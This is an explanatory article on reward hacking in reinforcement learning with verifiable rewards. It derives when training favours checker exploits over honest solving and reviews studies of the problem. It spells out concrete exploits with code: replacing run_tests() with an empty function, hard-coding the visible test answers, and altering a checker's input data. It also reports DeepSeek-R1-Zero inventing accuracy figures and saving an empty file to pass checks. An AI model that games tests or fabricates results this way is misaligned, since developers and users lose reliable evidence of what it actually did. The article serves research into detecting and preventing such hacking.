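# Expected reward of honest solving and of checker exploitation as tasks get harder

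## Training on a checker's verdict, and the two ways to pass it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the passing ones more likely. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way, and the method has since become common for improving models at mathematics and programming.

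The program that marks the model's answers is called the checker, or verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists three kinds: programs that compare a final answer with a known one, programs that run the model's code against tests, and programs that check whether the output follows a formatting rule. Researchers generally think checkers are harder to fool than the main alternative, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. But a checker still measures only something close to what its designer wants, so a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task. A common argument holds that this becomes more likely as tasks get harder.

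### One task and two exploits

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems from LeetCode, a website of interview exercises. In one problem, the program must return the largest number it can make by joining the binary forms of three whole numbers in any order. For 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 30, because 11, 1 and 10 join to make 11110.

In one training step, the model writes sixteen programs for this problem. The checker runs each one against a suite of tests, typically a few dozen. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. (Deng and colleagues gave 3 points for a pass and half a point for code that compiles, but 1 and 0 make the arithmetic easier.) The training algorithm then updates the model, and the next step uses other problems.

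An honest attempt tries to do the task as intended, whether or not it succeeds. The simplest correct program tries all six orders and keeps the largest result. A program that just joins the numbers from largest to smallest is also an honest attempt, even though it wrongly returns 29 for 1, 2 and 3.

An exploit is a repeatable way to pass the checker without doing the task. The prompt for this problem mentions that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but does not show that function. In Python, a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one with the same name, so the model can add its own version below a worthless solution:

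```python
def run_tests():
    pass
```

This function does nothing, so it raises no error. A checker that passes any program that runs without an error will reward the attempt, whatever the rest of the program returns. Deng and colleagues deliberately built in this loophole by giving the full reward to any attempt that passed either the real tests or the model's own replacement for them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment with the same weakness, in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, can overwrite the evaluation tests.

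The other exploit is to hard-code the test answers that the model can see. In a second set-up, which used the same pool of problems, Deng and colleagues let an attempt pass if it got just the worked examples in the prompt right. For the binary problem, the body of such a program could read:

```python
if nums == [1, 2, 3]: return 30
if nums == [2, 8, 16]: return 1296
return 0
```

Their models did write programs of this kind. One attempt at a grid-colouring problem returned 3, 6 and 580986 for three particular grid sizes and zero for all others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, built around much the same two tricks, hard-coding the test cases and editing the test files.

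The same two-line replacement for the test function works on any problem with that loophole, however hard the underlying algorithm is. Hard-coding requires a new table of answers for each problem and works only where the model can see or guess the test inputs.

### Reward hacking

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking: a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward rather than by doing what the reward was meant to measure. It is older than language models. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. They also gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the training process actually pays out. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for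 choosing what to do (a language model is a policy for choosing text), and J(π) is the average reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning just the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The coding checker is hackable in the same sense. Suppose one policy solves the binary problem honestly nine times in ten, and another always passes by overwriting the tests. Switching from the first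 to the second raises the checker's average reward from 0.9 to 1 and cuts the rate of working programs from 0.9 to 0.

By this definition almost every reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies is rich enough (all randomised policies, for instance), a proxy is unhackable only in uninteresting cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates these cases: either the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy, or both rank all policies identically. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. This definition fits a test suite well, since passing the tests is usually good evidence that a program works until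 a model starts optimising for the tests themselves.

A hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assumed nothing about the path training takes from one policy to another, and asked only whether a bad pair of policies exists. Finding out which way training will move a particular model requires looking at the update.

### How the update works

Most RLVR algorithms are policy-gradient methods. They sample attempts from the model, score them, and make each attempt more or less probable according to its score. Let x be the task, y an attempt at it, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that a model with parameters θ produces y when given x. The change in the parameters after one attempt is then proportional to

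$$A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the formula as a direction multiplied by a score. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this attempt more likely. The score, A(y), sets how far to move them, and a negative score reverses the direction, making the attempt less likely.

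This score is the advantage, the attempt's reward minus a baseline. Without a baseline, passing attempts would become more likely, but failures, with a reward of 0, would have no effect. With the average reward as the baseline, passes have a positive advantage and failures a negative one, so training also makes failed attempts less likely. Any baseline that does not depend on the attempt leaves the expected update unchanged. The baseline is used to reduce noise, which is considerable when every reward is either 0 or 1.

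Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek introduced and that most of the experiments on reward hacking in coding tasks rely on, gets its baseline from the attempts themselves. It samples a group of attempts at the same task, takes their mean reward μ and their standard deviation σ, and gives attempt i, with reward R_i, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

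Suppose 4 of the 16 programs for the binary problem pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Mroueh writes these advantages as √((1−p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure, where p is the pass probability. The advantage of a pass grows as p falls, so the update pushes harder towards each passing program when passes are rarer.

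If all sixteen programs pass or all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. This leaves the formula undefined, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The group then contributes no update from reward, whether it contains sixteen honest failures or sixteen successful exploits. GRPO often includes a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which can still change the parameters, though many developers now switch it off for reasoning tasks.

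Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the whole calculation for a group into one line. Let s_i be the gradient term for attempt i, the direction that makes that attempt more likely. If some attempts pass and some fail, the GRPO update for the task is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{s}_{\text{fail}}),$$

where the bars stand for the average over the passing attempts and the average over the failing ones. (They leave aside the drift penalty, and also a device called clipping, which limits the size of each change.) The model moves away from the average failure and towards the average pass. The size of the step depends on how mixed the group is, and peaks when half of the attempts pass.

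This formula distinguishes only between attempts that pass and attempts that fail. Suppose that, of the four passing programs, three try all six orders and the fourth overwrites the test function. All four get the same advantage of +1.73. GRPO also applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so the lines that define the fake run_tests() get as much credit as any line of a correct algorithm. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, argue that RLVR is vulnerable to reward hacking because it typically rewards the outcome without constraining the reasoning that led to it.

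### Honest success, exploit success and difficulty

Three probabilities describe a model on a given task. The honest success rate, h, is the probability that an honest attempt passes the checker. If 3 in 10 of the model's honest programs for the binary problem pass, h is 0.3. The exploit success rate, e, is the probability that an exploit attempt passes. It can be close to 1, as with the empty test function, but exploit attempts can also fail because the file doesn't compile or the replacement tests raise an error. The exploit attempt rate, w, is the probability that the model tries the exploit rather than an honest solution. A model can have a high e and a w near zero if it almost never tries an exploit that would almost always work.

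Difficulty here means a low h, so it depends on both the model and the task. Bay and Yearick likewise treat the success probability as a function of the model's parameters and the prompt. To put easy problems first in training, Deng and colleagues ranked problems by how often the initial model had solved them. LeetCode's "medium" and "hard" labels describe difficulty for human programmers, and a problem with either label may be routine for one model and out of reach for a smaller one. A problem can also stop being hard for a model partway through training if the model's honest attempts improve.

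The pass rate in a training log is a poor measure of how hard a problem is to solve honestly, because it counts honest passes and exploit passes together. If a model solves a problem honestly once in a hundred tries but passes most of the time by overwriting the tests, the problem will look easy.

The incentive argument is that once a task is hard enough for a model that its honest attempts pass less often than an exploit would, the exploit earns more reward on average. Training makes whatever earns more reward more probable, so it will push the model towards the exploit. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over sooner when training started with the easy problems than under many other orderings. One explanation they suggest is that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training. Correct attempts are rarer on those problems, so they compete less with any hack the model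 has discovered.

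## The argument, premise by premise

Several recent papers make the incentive argument, mostly in words. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models cheat on multi-step computing tasks and concluded that once honest solutions become complex enough relative to the available shortcuts, "optimization pressure favors exploits". Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues in terms of training signal that if the task is too hard, "reward hacking becomes the primary way to improve the gradient". Thaman compares how complicated honest solving and cheating are, while Prime Intellect compares how much improvement each still offers.

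The version of the argument that can be derived exactly compares expected rewards directly. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that can make either an unproved claim, which always earns b, or an honest attempt, which earns r if a checker accepts it. If the checker accepts honest attempts with probability h, training favours the unproved claim when b exceeds r·h. They also cite concurrent work by Li, Woo, Li and Park, which proves that when two rewards are equal, GRPO converges to whichever one the model obtains more reliably.

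### A model with two strategies

Suppose that on some task the model tries the exploit with probability w and makes an honest attempt otherwise. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and the success rates h and e are constants. The expected reward is then

$$J = (1-w)\,h + w\,e = h + w\,(e-h).$$

This is a straight line in w, which slopes upwards if e is greater than h. Training adjusts w only indirectly, through the model's parameters. The simplest way to represent this is with a single adjustable number z, called a logit, which can take any value and which the logistic function turns into a probability:

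$$w = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}.$$

At z = 0 the model picks the exploit half of the time, and at z = −4.6 about 1% of the time. The derivative of w with respect to z is w(1 − w), so by the chain rule

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = w(1-w)(e-h).$$

The factor w(1 − w) is positive whenever w is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on e − h. On average, training makes the exploit more likely if e is greater than h and less likely if e is smaller. The threshold, h = e, is the same whether the model tries the exploit once in a thousand attempts or once in two.

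The same formula comes out of adding up the updates from individual attempts. An exploit attempt moves z up by (1 − w) times its advantage, and an honest attempt moves z down by w times its advantage. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the general version of this rule: the logit of the option that the model tried changes in proportion to one minus that option's probability, so a rare option gets a large update each time it occurs. But rare options seldom occur. Exploit attempts happen with probability w and have an average advantage of e − J, while honest attempts happen with probability 1 − w and have an average advantage of h − J. The average movement of z is

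$$w(1-w)(e-J) - w(1-w)(h-J) = w(1-w)(e-h),$$

and the baseline J cancels.

The table below is for an exploit that works nine times in ten (e = 0.9) and that the model tries in one of every hundred attempts (w = 0.01). The last column divides the gradient by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does when its groups are large.

| Honest success rate h | e − h | Gradient w(1 − w)(e − h) | Gradient divided by σ |
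|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.0005 | −0.0023 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.0040 | +0.0079 |
| 0.05 | +0.85 | +0.0084 | +0.036 |

On the easiest task, training slowly removes the exploit. At h = 0.90 the two strategies are equally good, so training favours neither on average. On the two hardest tasks, training promotes the exploit, but not in proportion to difficulty. Between h = 0.5 and h = 0.05, honest success becomes ten times rarer, while the plain gradient only about doubles, because the gap e − h can never exceed e. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards, which raises the ratio between the two gradients to about four and a half, because rewards vary less on a task where almost every attempt fails.

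The division leaves the threshold where it was, at least for a single task with rewards of 0 and 1. Bay and Yearick's formula for the GRPO update moves the model from the average failure towards the average pass. In the two-strategy model this means that z rises exactly when exploits make up a larger share of the passes than of the failures, and that happens exactly when e is greater than h. (How many passes of each kind there are in total is a different comparison, and it can favour the honest strategy even while the exploit is gaining.)

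If an exploit always works, like the empty test function, e is 1 and the threshold is h = 1. Such an exploit has a higher expected reward than honest solving on every task the model solves less than 100% of the time, including quite easy ones. Greater difficulty strengthens this existing incentive. Honest attempts have the advantage on a range of easy tasks only if the exploit sometimes fails.

### Why the exploit's rise starts slowly

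The factor w(1 − w) is 0.0099 at w = 0.01, 0.09 at w = 0.1 and 0.25 at w = 0.5. It enters twice, once in the push on z and once in converting a change in z into a change in w. If z follows the gradient continuously, the exploit attempt rate therefore changes at the speed

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2(1-w)^2(e-h).$$

With the same e and h, w grows about 640 times faster at w = 0.5 than at w = 0.01. Solving the equation shows that going from 1% to 2% takes almost half the time w needs to climb from 1% to 50%, while going from 10% to 50% takes only about an eighth. The climb to 50% takes more than nine times as long if w starts at 0.1% instead of 1%. Above 50%, growth slows again because fewer honest attempts remain to compare with the exploit.

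The exact times shouldn't be taken literally, because real runs use finite, noisy steps and optimisers that rescale the gradient. With the natural gradient, another standard update, early growth is exponential and the slow phase is much less extreme. Under either rule, the curve in a training log could stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply, even if the task, the checker and the success rates don't change.

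### Selection among many strategies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, extend this kind of model to any number of strategies. They treat the language model as a mixture of fixed policies, which answers as policy i with probability w_i. Let r_i be the average reward of policy i over the training tasks, and let R̄ be the average reward of the whole mixture. If training can change only the weights, through one logit η_i for each policy, and follows the exact gradient, then

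$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

With one honest policy and one exploiting policy, the difference between the two logits takes the place of z. It grows at a rate of 2w(1 − w)(e − h), which is twice the earlier expression.

Barzdukas and colleagues proved two results about these dynamics. The first, concentration, is that unless all the rewards are equal, the weight of every policy with less than the highest average reward falls to zero. The size of the shortfall affects only the speed, so a strategy that passes 89% of the time eventually loses all its weight to one that passes 90% of the time. The second, amplification, is that among policies tied for the highest reward, one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead of the others. This happens because the difference between two tied policies' values of v_i = exp(−η_i), which is small when a policy is likely, stays constant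 while both values shrink, so the ratio of their weights keeps growing. They leave open whether the runner-up disappears altogether. They also note that the ratio would stay constant under the natural gradient, so amplification is less general than concentration. Where amplification applies, if the model happened to try one of two equally reliable exploits more often at first, that exploit would get further ahead.

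To test this on a real language model, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, to play two personas, Alice and Bob. The tasks were multiple-choice science questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob does the reverse. Each reply starts with the persona's name, so the active strategy is easy to identify. After fine-tuning on 1,500 example replies made from 375 questions, the model answered as Alice or Bob with a probability of about one half each.

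They then trained this model with GRPO on A questions only, rewarding the right answer but not the name. Averaged over five runs, the probability of Alice rose to about 1. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. B accuracy fell because the model now answered as Alice, who refuses B questions. The model could still answer the underlying questions, which were identical under both labels. Training on B questions instead selected Bob and reversed the result. The same pattern appeared in three other models. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on A questions and fell from 44% to zero on B questions.

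If Alice's share of the replies rises from half to all, accuracy on A questions should roughly double, but it rose only from 40% to 63%. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their evaluation, which always took the model's most likely reply and so magnified small imbalances between the personas. In a preliminary check with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%.

A larger version had twenty personas, each of which answered three of six kinds of question. After training on A, D and F questions, the model almost always used the persona that answered exactly those three. Nine other personas answered two of the three kinds and so earned about two-thirds as much reward, but the model almost stopped using them too, as concentration predicts. A third version comes close to testing amplification. Its personas answered questions labelled with years up to a cut-off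 of 2024, 2025 or 2026, and made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. The 2025 and 2026 personas do equally well on 2025 questions. After training on those questions, the model used the 2025 persona 81% of the time, so its ratio to the 2026 persona rose from three to one to at least four to one.

These results are evidence of selection between strategies, not of reward hacking. The checker had no flaw, and the persona that won on A questions did so by answering them correctly. Barzdukas and colleagues also installed the strategies in advance, several of them at substantial rates, whereas an exploit usually starts out rare and the model has to come across it. The results are still relevant to reward hacking because training selected one persona for passing more often, even though the reward wasn't based on persona.

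### A test with fixed success rates

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments bear more directly on the threshold, because one of their two strategies earns undeserved reward. In their main task, a 3-billion-parameter model judges whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Answering "derivable" earns a reward of b even without a valid proof, while answering "underivable" earns r only if the model also lists everything that does follow and the checker accepts the list. When the statement is underivable, answering "derivable" is therefore a bluff that always earns b. The checker accepted the list from one of their starting models 77% of the time (h = 0.77). The bluff should win if r·h/b is below 1 and lose if it is above 1.

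Ordinarily h changes during training, which would blur the comparison, so a control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave the honest answer a reward of r at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, regardless of the list's quality. This reproduces the two-strategy model's assumption that the honest strategy's chance of reward is constant. All nine lottery runs matched with checked runs below the threshold collapsed, meaning that the model gave the honest answer on at most 20% of underivable statements at the end. Four of those runs had a ratio of 0.95. In a lottery run with a ratio of 1.07, the model stayed honest. With a constant chance of reward, the outcome therefore switched near the formula's threshold. With the real checker, some runs just below the threshold recovered because honest attempts improved during training.

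Their analysis of GRPO gives an expression similar to the one above. In a group of n attempts, the expected push is (n − 1) times w(1 − w) times the gap in average reward, leaving out the division by σ. But they also find a second effect, which cannot appear in an analysis of a single task. An update on one task also changes the model's behaviour on others, where "derivable" is often the right answer. Early in training, this effect made some runs above the threshold drift towards bluffing before they turned back.

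### The seven premises

The derivation, and the step from it to a conclusion about hard tasks, rest on these assumptions:

1. Every attempt is of one kind. The model either tries to solve the task or uses the exploit, so each pass counts in favour of one strategy only. A program that contains a serious attempt at the algorithm and also an empty `run_tests()` doesn't fit this division.
2. The success rates stay fixed. In the derivative above, only w moves. In real training, the updates that change w also change how well the model programs, and how well it exploits.
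3. The model samples both kinds. At w = 0 the gradient is zero, whatever e is. Even at w = 0.01, a group of sixteen attempts contains an exploit only about 15% of the time.
4. The exploit is repeatable. The rate e has to describe something the model can do again. A faulty program that passes because the tests happened to miss its bug gives the model no such method.
5. The exploit is available on the tasks in question. Both h and e are rates on a particular task. Over a whole training set, the result of Barzdukas and colleagues concerns average rewards, and an exploit that passes 90% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest averages only 45%.
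6. Only passing affects the reward. If an honest pass pays r and an exploit pass pays b, the exploit gains when b·e exceeds r·h. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that in their setting, where payoffs differ, GRPO's division by σ also shifts the threshold, by an amount that depends on the group size and on how much success rates vary between tasks.
7. Difficulty lowers h more than e. Without this, the threshold h = e has no particular connection with hard tasks.

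The seventh premise is slightly too weak. Suppose h falls from 0.95 on an easy task to 0.5 on a hard one, while e falls from 0.3 to 0.25. Difficulty has lowered h far more than e, but honest attempts still pass twice as often as exploits. The conclusion follows only if h falls below e.

### Whether difficulty also lowers the exploit's success rate

Overwriting the test function fits the premise well because it works on easy and hard problems alike. Thaman's benchmark is similarly meant to make honest solving harder while keeping the task's interface and the available exploits the same. Each main task has a standard variant and a hard variant with two to ten times as much data, added decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls on hard variants, against 12 on standard ones. Exploitation was higher on the hard variants in all thirteen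 models.

That is weaker evidence about e than it looks. The hard variants also included stricter format rules and extra hidden checks, either of which could make some exploits fail more often. More importantly, Thaman's exploit rate counts runs whose logs show an exploit, and Thaman records separately whether the task was solved. The rate is therefore closer to w than to e, and it could rise even if exploits were becoming less likely to pass.

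With other exploits, e clearly does fall. Hard-coded answers almost never pass if the checker adds many hidden test cases to the visible ones. A program that guesses occasionally passes. If every answer is true or false with equal probability, a program that always returns "false" passes ten hidden tests about once in a thousand tries. If the answers are large numbers, guessing has practically no chance of passing.

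Harder steps sometimes also have hidden checks. In one of Thaman's task families, a model has to prepare data, train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script for the fourth step and found that it only required a report containing three numbers and a file with the right name. The model made up plausible numbers, saved an empty file and passed the automatic checks. The fifth step takes more work to solve honestly, and its grader runs the evaluation on hidden data, so that exploit would no longer work.

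Long tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a task has n steps and an honest model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its success rate is 0.9 to the power n, which falls from 0.9 for one step to 0.48 for seven. An exploit that tampers with the final verdict and works half of the time overtakes it at the seventh step. If the exploit must instead forge the result of each step, and each forgery gets through 70% of the time, its success rate over seven steps is 0.7 to the power seven, or about 0.08. Honest solving then stays ahead at every length. Thaman's chained tasks resemble this second case, because the grader recomputes what each intermediate file should contain and rejects forgeries that merely have the right format.

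Exploits can also require skill. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, each with a checker that has the matching flaw. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. One of the harder ones targets a checker that computes the expected answers from the same input data it passes to the submitted program. The program can alter that data so that every test becomes a case with a known answer. EleutherAI rates this as relatively difficult even for the best open-weight coding models. In its experiments, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, after fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploit types, found only about 35% of the exploits of 13 other types, even with explicit instructions to look for them.

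If e were 0.35 on every problem, exploiting the checker would have the higher expected reward only on problems that the model solves honestly less than 35% of the time. But 0.35 is an average over exploits that nearly always work and others that nearly always fail, and a model could get better at the harder exploits with practice.

The two success rates are most closely linked when the model is weak. A problem can be hard because the model is a poor programmer, which also makes the model worse at exploits that require programming. EleutherAI found that Qwen3-4B missed many types of exploit and that its honest programs tended to fail on edge cases. For a model like that, h and e are both low on much of the training set, and trivial exploits are the most likely to have a higher expected reward than honest solving.

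## Two meanings of the chance of passing

An exploit can have a much higher expected reward than honest solving and still produce few of the model's passes, because the model may rarely try it. On the hardest task in the earlier table, honest attempts pass 5% of the time (h = 0.05), the exploit works 90% of the time (e = 0.9), and the model tries it in 1% of attempts (w = 0.01). In 10,000 attempts, the model tries the exploit 100 times and passes 90 times. The other 9,900 attempts are honest, and 495 of them pass.

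Whether honest attempts "pass less often" than exploits depends on whether we compare success rates per attempt or total passes among all samples. Per attempt, the exploit succeeds 18 times as often (0.9 against 0.05). Among all samples, honest passes are 5.5 times as common, because they make up (1 − w)h = 0.0495 of samples and exploit passes make up only w·e = 0.009. The hacked share, the fraction of passes that are exploits, is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%.

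As tasks get harder, the exploit also overtakes honest solving at very different points in the two comparisons. The success rates are equal at h = 0.9, on a task that the model nearly always solves, while the pass frequencies are equal at about h = 0.009, on a task that it solves about once in 110 honest tries. The second figure depends on both the task and how often the model tries the exploit. If the model tried it in a tenth of its attempts, the pass frequencies would already be equal at h = 0.1.

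Papers make both comparisons, often without clearly distinguishing them. Bottman and Oblomkov's inequality compares average reward per attempt. Deng and colleagues suggest an explanation based on frequencies for why hacks take over on hard problems.

### What the parameters control

In the two-strategy model, training follows success per attempt, and w affects only the speed. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derived a more general formula that shows when this result holds. They assume that the checker is imperfect but fixed, and that training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate, without sampling noise. They sort attempts into correct passes, hacks and failures. They count any wrong answer that the checker accepts as a hack, even a buggy program that passes by luck, but in the example here every hack is an exploit.

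Let J be the pass rate, which is also the average reward, and let ℓ be the log odds of an exploit pass against an honest pass:

$$\ell = \log\frac{w\,e}{(1-w)\,h}.$$

The hacked share rises exactly when ℓ rises. In the example ℓ is about −1.7. Moya and colleagues show that it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = (\bar{s}_{\text{exploit}} - \bar{s}_{\text{honest}})\cdot\nabla J.$$

Here s̄_exploit is the gradient of the log of the exploit-pass frequency. It equals the average, over all exploit passes, of s_i, the gradient term that makes attempt i more likely. The term s̄_honest is the same average over honest passes. Moving the parameters along s̄_exploit − s̄_honest replaces honest passes with exploit passes, and training moves them along ∇J. If these two vectors point in broadly the same direction, the hacked share grows.

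Suppose, as before, that the only adjustable parameter is the logit z that sets w. Then ℓ equals z plus a constant, so the first factor is 1. The second factor is w(1 − w)(e − h), which is about +0.0084 here, so the hacked share grows even though honest passes are much more common.

Moya and colleagues also work through a model with three logits, one each for an honest pass, an exploit pass and a failure. The probability of each outcome is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all three exponentials. Here ℓ is the exploit pass's logit minus the honest pass's logit. Raising the exploit pass's logit takes probability from the other two outcomes in proportion to their size, and only what it takes from failures adds to the pass rate. The gradient of J for that logit is therefore w·e·(1 − J), and for the honest pass's logit it is (1 − w)h·(1 − J). Subtracting gives

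$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = (1-J)\,\bigl[w\,e - (1-w)\,h\bigr] = 0.9415 \times (0.009 - 0.0495) \approx -0.038.$$

With the same pass frequencies as before, the hacked share now falls. Both kinds of pass become more common, but honest passes initially grow by about 9.6% per unit of training time and exploit passes by only 5.8%. (The signs of the two rates are comparable. Their sizes aren't, because they come from models with different parameters.)

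The models give different results because an honest failure has a different effect in each. When the parameters control only the choice of strategy, every honest failure makes all honest attempts less likely, and 95% of honest attempts fail. When each outcome has its own logit, an honest failure makes only failing less likely. The model can then produce more honest passes without producing more honest failures, which means getting better at the task.

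A real language model lies between these extremes. The more that reinforcing an honest pass also raises the probability of honest attempts that fail, the closer the model is to a pure choice of strategy. Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery runs were close to that extreme, because rewarded honest attempts shared no feature that unrewarded ones lacked, so training could usefully change only how often the model made honest attempts. This fits the switch they found near the point where honest solving and exploitation earned equal average reward.

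Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured how strongly two attempts at the same problem reinforce each other by calculating the dot product of their gradient terms. To a first approximation, this is proportional to how much reinforcing one attempt raises the log probability of the other. They took correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, and had another language model sort them by method. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other far more than solutions that used different methods, which had little or negative effect on each other.

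This supports the idea that updates select whole strategies. But Huang and his co-authors compared correct solutions only with other correct solutions. Choosing between the two models above would require the same measurement between correct and failed attempts by the same method.

### Hack bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues split their formula into two parts. Write q for the hacked share and s̄_fail for the average gradient term over failures. Then the hacked share grows if and only if

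$$(\bar{s}_{\text{exploit}} - \bar{s}_{\text{honest}})\cdot(\bar{s}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{s}_{\text{fail}}) \;+\; q\,\lVert\bar{s}_{\text{exploit}} - \bar{s}_{\text{honest}}\rVert^2 \;>\; 0.$$

They call the second term hack bias. It comes from the reward for exploits, so it is proportional to their share of the passes and can never be negative. If the gradient terms stayed the same, an increase in that share would strengthen the bias, which would make the share grow faster.

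The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, describes the effect of a hypothetical update that moves the model away from failures and towards honest passes only. Leakage is positive if this update would still favour exploits over honest passes, and negative if it would favour honest passes. Negative leakage can outweigh hack bias.

The table gives both terms for the running example. Multiplying their sum by J(1 − J), about 0.055, gives the rates calculated above.

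| What the parameters control | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Rate of change of ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of strategy | −0.001 | 0.154 | 0.153 | +0.0084 |
| Each outcome separately | −1 | 0.308 | −0.692 | −0.038 |

When the parameters control only the choice of strategy, leakage is almost zero. Nearly all failures are honest attempts, so moving from failures towards honest passes barely changes the strategy, and even a small hack bias is enough for exploits to gain. With separate logits, the same movement directly favours honest passes over exploits, and exploits gain only if they already make up more than half of the passes.

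Moya and colleagues tested their condition in a contextual bandit, a simplified learning problem in which the model sees a prompt, picks a response from a fixed list and receives a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 responses that the checker rejected. All the responses shared four adjustable parameters, so reinforcing one response also made similar responses more likely. Every run started with a pass rate of two-thirds.

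In the main runs, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at four times the hacked share, so the hacked share should grow at first if it starts above 25% and shrink if it starts below. With an initial hacked share of 10%, the pass rate and the correct-response rate both rose throughout the run. At 30%, the correct-response rate rose at first and later fell, while the pass rate kept rising. At 50%, the correct-response rate fell from the start. Replacing the four-parameter model with a small neural network gave the same three patterns.

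The middle case shows that neither simple comparison holds as a general rule. At a hacked share of 30%, hacks made up 20% of all responses and correct passes about 47%, yet the hacked share grew. Comparing pass frequencies would have led us to expect it to shrink. Success per attempt gives no prediction here, because each response in the bandit always passes or always fails, so there is no honest or exploiting strategy that sometimes fails.

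It also shows that a growing hacked share doesn't immediately mean fewer correct answers. Correctness is J(1 − q), so it falls only when

$$J\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dJ}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift towards hacks costs more correct answers than the rising pass rate adds. Someone watching only the number of correct answers could therefore miss the early growth of an exploit.

In further runs, Moya and colleagues changed only the responses that the checker rejected. The initial pass rate was still two-thirds and the initial hacked share 30%, but leakage started at +1, −1 or −3, depending on the rejected responses. At +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. At −1 it began to fall later, and at −3 it kept rising throughout the plotted range. So correctness can rise in one training run and fall in another with the same initial pass rate, because the rejected responses have different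 features.

### A language model that copies the hint

Moya and colleagues then trained an actual language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which is tiny by current standards. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and the model had to apply it to a sequence of six digits. The correct answer had twelve digits, but the checker tested only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and errors in the rest, so the model could pass the checker by copying the hint without solving the task.

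Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that fail. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, using only 320 responses in total. On test prompts, the average pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the rate of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of passing answers that were hacks rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. These rates changed in the same direction in all five repetitions. They also did so in all five runs from a starting model that had seen fewer failing examples, where the rate of correct answers ended at 0.5%.

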